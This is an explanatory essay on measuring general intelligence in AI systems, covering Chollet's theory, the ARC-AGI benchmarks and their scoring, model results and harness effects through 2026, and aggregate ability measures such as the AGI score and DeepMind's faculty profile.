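Chollet's measure differs from Legg and Hutter's mainly in that it counts priors and experience against a system. In Legg and Hutter's measure, learning helps an agent collect rewards, but an agent with the right answers built in does at least as well. When critics object that a giant lookup table could therefore score well, Legg and Hutter reply that they don't care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or stored answers. By Chollet's measure, the table would have very low intelligence because its designers supplied all the answers.

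The two accounts also differ on whether a test should be centered on humans. Legg and Hutter wanted a scale with no bias toward any species. Chollet thinks that human intelligence is specialized for the kinds of problems people face, and that a useful test therefore has to choose a range of tasks, which should be a human range if the test is meant for comparison with people.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's theory, doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that learning efficiently is one way of showing intelligence. Efficient learning is therefore worth testing even if it is not all there is to intelligence.

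### A puzzle with falling squares

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to limit the priors and experience that solvers can draw on and to keep them similar for people and machines. It has 1,000 handmade puzzles on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colors. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids that follow the same hidden rule. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

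The puzzles rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from birth or learn very early. It includes counting, basic geometry, and the idea that objects persist and can block one another. The puzzles don't use language or cultural symbols. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing the solution to one should not solve the next. Chollet also kept some puzzles secret.

Here is a small invented puzzle in the same style, on a five-by-five black grid. The first input has a blue square at the top of column 2, and in the output it is at the bottom. The rule could be "move down four rows" or "fall to the bottom row." The second input has a red square at the top of column 4 and a gray one in the middle of the same column. In the output, the gray square hasn't moved and the red one is directly above it, in row 2. This rules out both guesses and suggests that colored squares fall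 until something stops them, while gray squares stay put.

The test input has a green square at the top of column 1, a yellow one just below it and a gray one at the bottom. The yellow square should fall to row 4, and the green one should land on top of it in row 3. Neither example showed two squares falling in the same column. A person fills this gap with knowledge of how solid objects behave. In Chollet's terms, that knowledge is the prior, the two examples are the experience, and the need to stack the squares is part of the generalization difficulty.

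Chollet himself listed several weaknesses of the test. He had not measured how much generalization each puzzle required or established that a high score predicted ability at anything else. He also warned that 1,000 puzzles might contain too little variety.

### How ARC-AGI-1 fell

Developers found several ways to raise the score, and most of them fit Chollet's description of buying skill. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report by ARC Prize, 913 teams entered the first contest in 2020, and the winning program solved about 20% of the secret puzzles. Its programmers had written a library of basic operations on grids, and the program tried combinations of them until one fit the examples. Much of the knowledge needed to solve the puzzles therefore came from the programmers.

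Making language models far bigger hardly helped them solve ARC-AGI-1's puzzles over five years in which they overtook people on many other tests. This is the best evidence that the benchmark measured something those other tests didn't. ARC Prize reported that even in March 2026, the latest language models did poorly on it if they had to answer without reasoning first.

In the 2024 contest, the best score rose to 53.5%, largely because of test-time training, in which a system briefly retrains itself on each puzzle's examples before answering. Such a system does some learning during the test, as Chollet had intended.

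ARC Prize announced a much larger jump on December 20, 2024. OpenAI's o3, which produces long chains of reasoning before it answers, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated cost of about $20 per puzzle. With about 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%, which at the same rate would have cost over $3,000 per puzzle. ARC Prize later raised these cost estimates. People need about 30 seconds for an average puzzle. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on about three-quarters of the public training puzzles.

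ARC Prize sees o3 as the start of a real change, in which models can adapt to problems they have not seen. The timing supports this view, because scores jumped when models began to reason at length, not when they only grew larger. But o3 also had practice puzzles and a great deal of computing power, and the score alone can't show how much each contributed.

The benchmark is now saturated. On ARC Prize's *Results* page, ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have exactly the same score of 98.5%.

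### ARC-AGI-2 lasted about a year

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The format is the same, but a puzzle may combine several rules, apply them in sequence or use shapes as symbols. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, ten times as long as before. More than 400 untrained people tried the puzzles to make sure that somebody could solve each one. This does not show that a typical person could solve them all.

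At first, the best models solved few of the new puzzles. AI Stats' *ARC-AGI-2* page, which collects published results, lists OpenAI's o3 Pro at 4.9% in June 2025 and GPT-5 at 9.9% in August. A team from the chipmaker Nvidia won that year's contest with 24%. By June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 89.2%, and in November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%, just ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (94.2%) and Claude Fable 5.2 (93.8%).

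Contest entries improved almost as fast. On December 4, 2026, ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85%, the threshold for a grand prize unclaimed since 2024. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on the secret puzzles, and EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same figure.

Contest entries like Chen's run offline under strict limits on computing power and are built specifically for ARC puzzles. If these specialized systems can score above 90%, the same score from a general-purpose model doesn't show that it is general. Evidence of generality has to come from the other things the model can do.

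### A color code nobody had mentioned

ARC Prize has published evidence against its own benchmarks. Its testers give each puzzle to a language model as a grid of digits. The ARC website shows each digit as a color, such as green for 3 and magenta for 6, but the testers' prompt mentioned neither the colors nor the name ARC-AGI. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think nevertheless wrote "Target is Green (3)" in its reasoning and later described a pattern as "Magenta (6)," correctly matching both digits to the website's colors.

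ARC Prize concludes that ARC data is so well represented in the model that a grid of digits was enough to elicit the color code. That seems right, but Gemini 3 could have learned the color code from the hundreds of public puzzles and years of online discussion and software, without ever seeing a secret puzzle. Knowing that 3 means green also doesn't help much with finding a rule. The episode shows that Gemini 3 recognized the format, but not how much of its score came from practice.

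More seriously, ARC Prize suspects that developers, on purpose or not, trained their models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. ARC puzzles suit this because a computer can check the answers. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles and solve them, use a program to keep the correct solutions, train the model on the reasoning behind those, and repeat. ARC Prize thinks this could produce millions of puzzles. Ordinary software, such as the generator in *ARC-GEN* (2025), can also produce new examples that imitate the original puzzles.

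For the commercial models this is still a suspicion, because ARC Prize's only published evidence is the color code. But the method clearly works, since Nvidia's team used generated puzzles and test-time training to win the 2025 contest. Its model was tiny by current standards, with 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

### When practice replaces learning

Suppose a model has trained on ten thousand generated puzzles about falling squares. In some, gray squares block the way, in others squares pile up, and in a few both happen. When the model gets the puzzle with the green and yellow squares, it hardly has to adapt. It only needs to recognize the type and apply a solution it already has. The puzzle is still secret and the model has never seen that exact grid, so a search for copied test items would find nothing.

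In Chollet's formula, those ten thousand puzzles would count as experience and so lower the model's measured intelligence. The ARC score counts only solved puzzles, so it has no such penalty. It could stand in for a measure of learning while the puzzles were unfamiliar to everyone who tried them, because everyone's experience was low. Now that developers can produce practice puzzles, a score of 95.8% mainly shows skill at ARC puzzles, and Chollet's original objection to measuring skill applies to ARC too.

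The models may still be able to learn. A model that has practiced on a million puzzles still has to work out which rule applies from two or three examples, and it may have picked up general habits of reasoning along the way. People also bring prior experience to the puzzles, since an adult has spent decades watching objects fall and pile up. The scores don't show how well a model would do on problems much less like the ones it practiced on.

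ARC Prize tries to measure efficiency by plotting each system's score against its cost per task on the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, on the grounds that intelligence means solving problems with minimal resources. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, and took this as support for Chollet's theory.

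But cost per task is a poor substitute for the efficiency in Chollet's formula, because it leaves out the training a model had before the test. A model with more practice may recognize a puzzle sooner and need less computation to answer it. The extra training would make the model look more efficient on the leaderboard, even though it would be less efficient by Chollet's measure.

A fairer test of learning would limit the training data. Mithil Vakde, an independent researcher, came close to this. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes his small model, which started untrained and learned only from the roughly 1,000 ARC puzzles, with the answers to the test grids hidden, in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. It solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7% in ARC-AGI-2. Vakde argues that the benchmark is far from saturated for systems that learn from so little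 data. Because the evaluation puzzles are public, he could have adjusted his design to suit them, so the 44% may somewhat overstate the model's ability. Even so, anyone can estimate how much experience his model had, which is impossible for GPT-6.2.

Such limits would be hard to apply to commercial models, whose developers rarely disclose their training data. Testers can instead check whether a model that solves a puzzle can reuse the rule in closely related tasks, as *PotARCin* (2026) does with ARC-AGI-1. With the falling squares, a tester might show a finished grid and ask whether it follows the rule. A model that understood the rule should be able to answer, while one that had only learned to produce output grids might not.

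ARC Prize responds by making its secret puzzles different in kind from any public examples, so that practice on the public ones helps less. ARC-AGI-3 also replaces still grids with interactive games that come without instructions. Designers used to rely mainly on secrecy, but now they also have to predict what developers will be able to generate.

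## What did it show when a model passed ARC-AGI-3?

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 on March 25, 2026, when the best AI models scored below 1%. On September 3, ARC Prize announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%. How much this score means depends on how ARC Prize counts a player's moves, which people it compares the model with, and how much it lets the model remember.

### Games without instructions

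ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games, which ARC Prize calls environments. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colors and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy tutorial, and the later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. ARC Prize tells a model that it is playing a game, that it should win and how to submit a move, but never explains the rules or what counts as winning.

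Suppose a game shows a white square, a blue wall with a gap in it, and a gray outline in the far corner. The player presses keys to see what they do, notices that the gap closes every third turn, guesses that the white square belongs in the outline, and works out a route that reaches the gap while it is open. ARC Prize calls these four abilities exploration, modeling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. The earlier ARC puzzles mostly tested modeling, because the examples were provided and the task was always to produce the missing grid.

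ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, describes several rules for the game designers. Like the older puzzles, the games rely only on core knowledge, so they contain no letters or numbers, and green never means "go." The designers treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined. After the tutorial, random play should almost never complete a level.

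Twenty-five of the games are public. ARC Prize uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, which requires sending the games to the companies' servers and carries a small risk of leaks. It keeps the last 55 for its contest and shows them to very few people. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize made more games private than public to give developers less to practice on, and it built the private games around mechanics that mostly don't appear in the public ones.

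### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summed up the gap as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." This sounds as if a typical person finishes every game. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, for example, said that humans reliably score above 90%.

The 100% claim is that people can solve every game. ARC Prize had about ten members of the public try each one and kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. It tested 414 candidates this way and dropped or revised those that were too hard. The 100% therefore partly reflects how ARC Prize chose the games.

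Individual people did much worse. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, all ten players finished one public game, but only two of fourteen finished another. Across the 25 public games, the published counts add up to 145 completed games in 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% under the benchmark's scoring rule.

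The human score of 100% and the AI score of under 1% measure different things. The human score describes what the best of a small group could do on each game, while the AI score is one model's average over all the games. The forum post *momom2's Shortform* called the contrast "basically p-hacking," meaning that ARC Prize chose its method to get a striking result. That is too harsh, because ARC Prize published the selection rule and the data behind it.

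### Twice the moves for a quarter of the credit

ARC Prize scores a model on how many levels it finishes and how many moves it needs. For each level it finishes:

level score = (human baseline ÷ the model's moves)²

The human baseline is the median number of moves among people who completed that level on their first try. With an even number of people, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts. If the baseline is 10 moves, a model that takes 10 gets 100% and one that takes 20 gets 25%. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline, so the lowest score for a finished level is 4%.

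Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last, for a total of 15. A model that finishes only the first four can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however few moves it makes. If it takes twice as many moves as a human on all four, it gets a quarter of that, about 17%. The total score is the average over all games.

Because of the squaring, a low total can be misleading. An agent that finished every level of every game in twice as many moves as a human would score 25%. An agent that played a quarter of the games perfectly and completed no levels in the rest would get the same score.

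A model can earn a small bonus for beating the baseline, but the technical report is inconsistent about how large the bonus can be. Its text caps a level's score at 115%, while its formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow a score of about 132%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, which contains the current rules, sets the maximum level score at 115%. It also caps each game's score, so the total can't exceed 100%.

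Because of the bonus, a model can get a perfect total without matching human efficiency on every level, although ARC Prize has described a perfect total as requiring this. If a model earns 1.15 on each of the first four levels of a five-level game, it can take almost 20% more moves than the baseline on the last level and still get 100% for the game.

The median baseline is also stricter than it sounds, because it excludes everyone who got stuck. In one public game, only two of twelve people finished the last level. The slower of those two set the baseline, so a model that matches it has done better than the other ten.

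### From under 1% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led the official results with 0.50%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.40%), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (0.20%) and xAI's Grok 4.20 (0.10%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record to 7.8% on July 9. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's new model reached 30.2% two weeks later.

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and keeps only the model's own notes. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves hidden reasoning between moves and replaces the older part of a long record with a summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

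ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers. These are four of the six levels it tried, with the cost of each run on the semi-private games to the nearest $100:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
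| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Astra scored higher and cost less with the Provider Adapter at every level of effort. Even with reasoning effort set to none, it scored 96.7%, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. The odd order of the two lowest Standard scores is harder to explain. Perhaps a model with its hidden reasoning turned off does more of its reasoning in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. The order could also be chance, because ARC Prize reports a single run of each test, not an average.

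The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. It points out that most of the testers' pay is for their time, and that the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game if bought as electricity.

Astra also needed fewer moves than people. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even after they could finish the games. ARC Prize found instead that advanced models tend either to miss how a game works or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as a person.

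Other companies caught up within weeks. ARC Prize lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October, followed in November by Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100.00%. The best models had saturated ARC-AGI-3 within eight months of its release. It still distinguishes between weaker models, such as Grok 4.7 at 10.05% and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%.

### How much of the score came from the harness?

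ARC Prize ran GPT-5.6 Sol in the Standard harness, where it scored 7.8%, and Astra with the Provider Adapter, where it scored 99.9%. News reports often compare the two scores, but Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that they come from different tests. Her own publication, The Next Web, had made the same comparison. The mistake is still easy to make because ARC Prize's results page lists both scores in one column without naming the harness.

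A fair comparison of the two models uses the same harness for both. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, so changing the model added 55 points. Switching Astra to the Provider Adapter added the remaining 37.

Constantin's headline therefore goes too far. The Provider Adapter contains no knowledge of the games and can't play them. It also helped the older model, Sol, much less. In July, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI tested it with preserved reasoning and compaction. The public and semi-private games may differ in difficulty, so the comparison with Astra is rough, but a gap of about 60 points is hard to explain unless Astra is a better model.

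Some results with other harnesses suggest that earlier models could do more than their official scores showed. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, August 2026) reports that an agent built on GPT-5.6 won all 183 public levels. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar score for Opus 5, whose official score was 30.2%. Neither result is strong evidence about learning a game on first contact. Bedi's project lets agents learn from one another, and a weaker model in it scored 96.42% after reading manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. ARC Prize has also published recordings of people solving the public games, and its own demonstration program scores 100% on those games by replaying human moves.

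### A player who forgets its own plans

OpenAI looked into Sol's low score because the model had finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* but could barely play these much smaller games. It found that ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol still had its recent moves and the short notes that went with them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

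The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold only about 42 screens. One public game has a level that takes people around 50 moves. A model could therefore lose the record of how a level began before reaching the end.

OpenAI argues that its models can use their earlier reasoning both in training and in its products, so a test that removes that reasoning measures a setup no customer uses. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the comparison with people supports its argument. ARC Prize's human testers could remember their thinking from earlier in the game. If they had forgotten their plans after every move and kept only a few notes, their scores would surely have been lower too.

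ARC Prize originally refused to use harnesses for official scores, arguing in its technical report that future AGI systems "will not need task-specific external handholding." It had good evidence that harnesses can make scores misleading. Researchers at Duke University had built a harness using a few of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another. The researchers had supplied a strategy that worked for some games without making the model better at learning new ones.

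The Provider Adapter is different because OpenAI made its memory features for general use. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet drew this distinction in response to OpenAI's July results. He ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer could use. He admitted that letting each company use its own settings created "a potential parity issue," but thought this was fine if testers reported the settings and costs clearly.

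ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses. This changes its practice more than its principle, since it originally objected mainly to help designed for the task. The report had predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would eventually become part of the models. The Standard harness shows how models from different companies perform under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a company's complete system can do.

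The second question matters more for a claim that a system has reached human-level ability, and preserved memory is a fair part of the test. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should also be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. Astra's 62.7% falls short of that, though it may still exceed an average person's score if people do about as well on the semi-private games as on the public ones.

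It is unclear which of the two memory features helped Astra more. The Provider Adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, when there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve. This suggests that much of the gain came from the handling of long records. A run with only one feature turned on would settle the question.

### Did Astra learn as efficiently as a person?

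ARC Prize's results are evidence that Astra learned the games as it played them. ARC Prize scored it on private games whose mechanics mostly don't appear in the public ones, so memory of the public games can't explain much of its score. The notes by Astra that ARC Prize has published come from public games, so they are weaker evidence, but they show how it kept track of a game. In one game with colored mechanisms that change length, Astra recorded which cell to click for each control and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2." In a separate test on another public game, where Astra could run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, then added others to handle fights with guards and predict how patrols would move.

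Doing well on the games also took more than practice on ARC's older puzzles. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

But the claim that Astra learns as *efficiently* as people rests on counting moves, and ARC Prize does not count thinking as a move. A model can consider hundreds of possibilities before pressing a key without lowering its score. Human testers were asked to stop after about 20 minutes on a game, and they earned their bonus for finishing it, not for finishing it in few moves. They therefore had good reason to find out what a key does by just pressing it. The human baseline may be higher than the number of moves people would need if they were trying to save them. Neither the testers nor the models knew how ARC Prize would score them, but the comparison is still partly between two styles of play.

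Like the older ARC scores, this one does not measure how much practice a model had before the test. ARC Prize warned in its technical report that developers could train models on large numbers of artificial games that resemble ARC-AGI-3. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did so.

ARC Prize checks for this kind of practice partly by comparing scores on the public and semi-private games. A model trained heavily on the public games should do unusually well on them. To interpret the gap, though, a tester has to know which set is harder. The technical report described the private games as significantly more difficult, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones.

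The result is best read as showing that Astra, with its memory intact, can learn a new game of this kind in about as few moves as the people who finished it, and usually fewer. This is an achievement, and no model could do it six months earlier. But it doesn't show that Astra learns as efficiently as humans in general.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the Astra briefing by saying, "Welcome to the AGI era." He was more tentative about whether Astra itself could mark the arrival of AGI, telling reporters, "I think it might be about this model." According to Fried, he left it to users to decide whether the model met the definition.

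Passing ARC-AGI-3 could not have settled whether the model was AGI under OpenAI's own definition, which concerns most economically valuable work. Moving colored squares around a grid is not economically valuable, and a system that learns such games well might still be unable to run a payroll department. The result is more relevant to ARC Prize's definition, the ability to acquire any skill a human can as efficiently as a human, though that covers far more than turn-based games on a small grid.

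ARC Prize gave much the same explanation for not calling Astra an AGI. The games are deterministic, so the same move in the same situation always has the same result, and each has a fixed goal that a player can reach. Many problems outside the test have neither property. A manager who repeats last year's successful campaign may get a different result, and a scientist choosing a research topic has no fixed goal to reach.

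This can look like a test-maker changing the standard after a model has met it, and ARC Prize's earlier statements encouraged that impression. In April it wrote that AGI is here "when a system can learn like a human," and presented its human data as proof that AI had not reached that point. On an earlier page about the benchmark, it had written that as long as the gap between people and AI remained, "we do not have AGI."

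A large gap between AI and human performance on simple games is good evidence that a system lacks general intelligence, because a generally intelligent system should be able to play them. Closing the gap removes that evidence, but the system may still fail at other things people can do. ARC Prize says it made clear at launch that a top score would not prove AGI. It is now considering how to test whether AI systems can improve themselves and produce open-ended innovations, which ARC-AGI-3 does not measure.

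## Can general intelligence be scored one ability at a time?

A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 does not show whether a model can follow a film, remember last week's meeting or notice that someone is joking. Psychologists avoid this problem when testing people by giving them a battery of short tests, each of a different ability. Two groups of researchers have proposed the same for AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues add the results up into a single AGI score, while Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind would keep them separate.

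### A map of human abilities

The AGI score is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. To develop it, Raymond Cattell, John Horn, John Carroll and other psychologists sorted human abilities into groups using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people with large vocabularies also tend to know a lot of history, but are no better than others at rotating shapes in their heads, the vocabulary and history tests probably draw on an ability that the shapes test doesn't.

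The theory has three layers, as Fourati (2025) explains in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. The general factor *g* is at the top, above broad abilities such as reasoning, knowledge and processing speed. Each broad ability covers several narrow ones, such as working out a rule from examples. The theory draws on more than a century of test results, and nearly all the major intelligence tests now follow it.

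Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and made each worth up to 10 points. The table shows a typical task for each ability and the points they gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability | A typical task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
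| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat pattern won't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
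| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4, but ten of them were for vision and hearing, which the tested version of GPT-4 lacked. Neither model got any of the four retrieval points for avoiding made-up facts. A sample question for this ability asks about Napoleon's strategy in South Africa, where he never fought.

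The scale stops at what a well-educated adult can do. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so a model that proved a famous conjecture would score no higher. The cap keeps a system that excels in only one field from looking general, but it also hides how far a system surpasses people.

The project's website still gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, not for any models released in 2026. The newer models' success on ARC's puzzles would not change the total much, because such puzzles count toward on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 was only three points short of the maximum. GPT-5 lost far more points on memory, vision and speed.

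### Does a notebook count as memory?

Long-term memory storage is the ability to retain new information from recent experience. A tester might ask the model to summarize the ending of a novel it was shown the day before, or to format a balance sheet according to a standard discussed earlier that week. GPT-5 scored zero on this ability, although it could retrieve a great deal of what it had learned in training. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia, because the user has to explain everything again each time.

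Developers have found ways around the problem, such as having a model hold an entire codebase in its working memory or look up facts in a database. The paper calls these workarounds "capability contortions," which use a strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another. It argues that a long working memory is expensive and can't hold weeks of accumulated material, and that a database is no substitute for memory of the system's own experience. A real solution might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as it learns.

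It is unclear how many points for memory a system should get if it keeps good notes. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, did much better on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory features. Burnell and colleagues would ask only how well the whole system keeps track of information over time, whatever the mechanism. A system that used its notes to say on Friday what the user asked for on Monday would pass. It would also pass the sample tasks in *A Definition of AGI*, even though the paper's argument about contortions suggests that it shouldn't.

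The problem is harder because the AGI score has no official set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and let anyone grade a model with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train for the score than for a fixed benchmark. But two careful graders could differ by up to ten points on the same system just because they disagree about notes.

### What an average assumes

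Suppose one system scores 90% in nine domains and 0% in memory storage, while another scores 81% in all ten. Both have an arithmetic mean of 81%, but most people would probably call the second system more general. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0% for the first system and 81% for the second.

Both are cases of the generalized mean:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

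Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten domain scores, from 0 to 1, and the exponent p controls how much a high score can make up for a low one. The lower p is, the more the weakest scores count. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but the result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0.

| Exponent | Kind of mean | Assumption about compensation | 90% in nine domains, 0% in one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | A point gained anywhere makes up for a point lost anywhere else | 81% |
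| 0.5 | In between | Strengths make up for only part of a weakness | 73% |
| 0 | Geometric | Doubling one score makes up for halving another, but nothing makes up for a zero | 0% |
| −1 | Harmonic | Strengths make up for very little, and the weakest scores dominate | 0% |
| Toward −∞ | Minimum | Strengths make up for nothing | 0% |

Fourati argues that the arithmetic mean makes lopsided systems look too general. In people, reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on long-term memory, so a severe weakness in one ability holds back others. But the minimum is too strict to be useful, because it wouldn't register any progress until the weakest ability improved. His solution is to calculate the generalized mean for every p from −1 to 1 and take the average of the results. He calls this a coherence-based measure. It gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. (He used an earlier version of the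 scores, in which GPT-5's arithmetic mean was 58%.)

GPT-5's coherence score of 24% depends partly on a technical choice. He replaces zeros with 0.000001 so that the formulas don't fail, which is why he reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 when the true one is 0%. Without this floor, the coherence score would be about 22%, so a value this small makes little difference to it. But he also describes the floor as the lowest ability a test can detect, and few tests can detect one part in a million. With a floor of 1%, the coherence score would be about 36%.

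The measure is also very sensitive to small gains from zero. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage but is otherwise no better. Its arithmetic mean would be only three points higher, but his formula would give it more than 50%, over twice GPT-5's score. He sees this as a sign of how much one bottleneck matters. This sensitivity could also make a chart of progress misleading, because adding a crude memory feature would look like major progress toward AGI.

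As a check, he compares his results with other benchmarks. GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support because the percentages measure different things, and nobody would take GPT-6.2's 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 as an estimate of its overall generality.

A deeper problem is that some gaps matter less than others. A mathematician who was born deaf might score close to zero in auditory processing. Their geometric mean would be low or zero, and even their arithmetic mean could not be much above 90%, yet nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence. Losing the ability to form new memories would be far more disabling, but every formula in the table treats the two losses alike. A better score would need evidence about which abilities people can do without.

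Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, which fits badly with an arithmetic mean. They also say that equal weights are only one reasonable choice, warn that the total can hide critical failures, and recommend publishing all ten results alongside the total.

The choice of mean doesn't affect which systems meet their 100% threshold for AGI, though, because all of these formulas give 100% only to a system with full marks in every domain. The dispute is about how to describe systems below that threshold.

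### DeepMind's profile

A tester who publishes ten separate results doesn't have to choose how to average them. The framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 produces a profile of ten "faculties." Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

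Unlike the list behind the AGI score, this one treats learning, attention and metacognition as separate abilities and leaves out speed, which depends partly on hardware. The team would instead record how fast a system is at every kind of task.

The testing has three steps. First, the system attempts several tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be secret, vary in format and difficulty, and isolate one faculty as far as possible. An independent organization should check the tasks and the results. Second, a large, representative sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. If the AI can search the internet during a history test, the people can too, although the test then no longer measures memory. Third, the testers calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty.

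A system might outperform 95% of people at reasoning and only 20% at learning. The team expects a system below the human median in any faculty to struggle with at least some real-world tasks. A system above the median in all ten faculties is likely to do well in many settings, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

Scoring above the median in all ten faculties is a high standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only about 1 person in 1,000 would meet it. Human abilities tend to go together, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 (where 1 would be a perfect match) and scores followed a bell curve, only 1 person in 11 would meet it. A system could therefore miss this standard and still be more capable than a typical person.

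The profile also doesn't get rid of averaging. Memory, for example, includes knowing facts, remembering particular events and remembering to do something later. A language model may be far better than people at the first and far worse at the others. Someone has to combine these into one result for memory, and Burnell and colleagues leave open how. A simple average would hide the gaps within memory, as the AGI score hides gaps between abilities.

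### What the Kaggle contest produced

DeepMind did not have enough good tests to produce a profile. When Burnell and Kelly announced the framework, DeepMind launched a contest on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, to find tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. It offered $200,000 in prizes and gave entrants a month.

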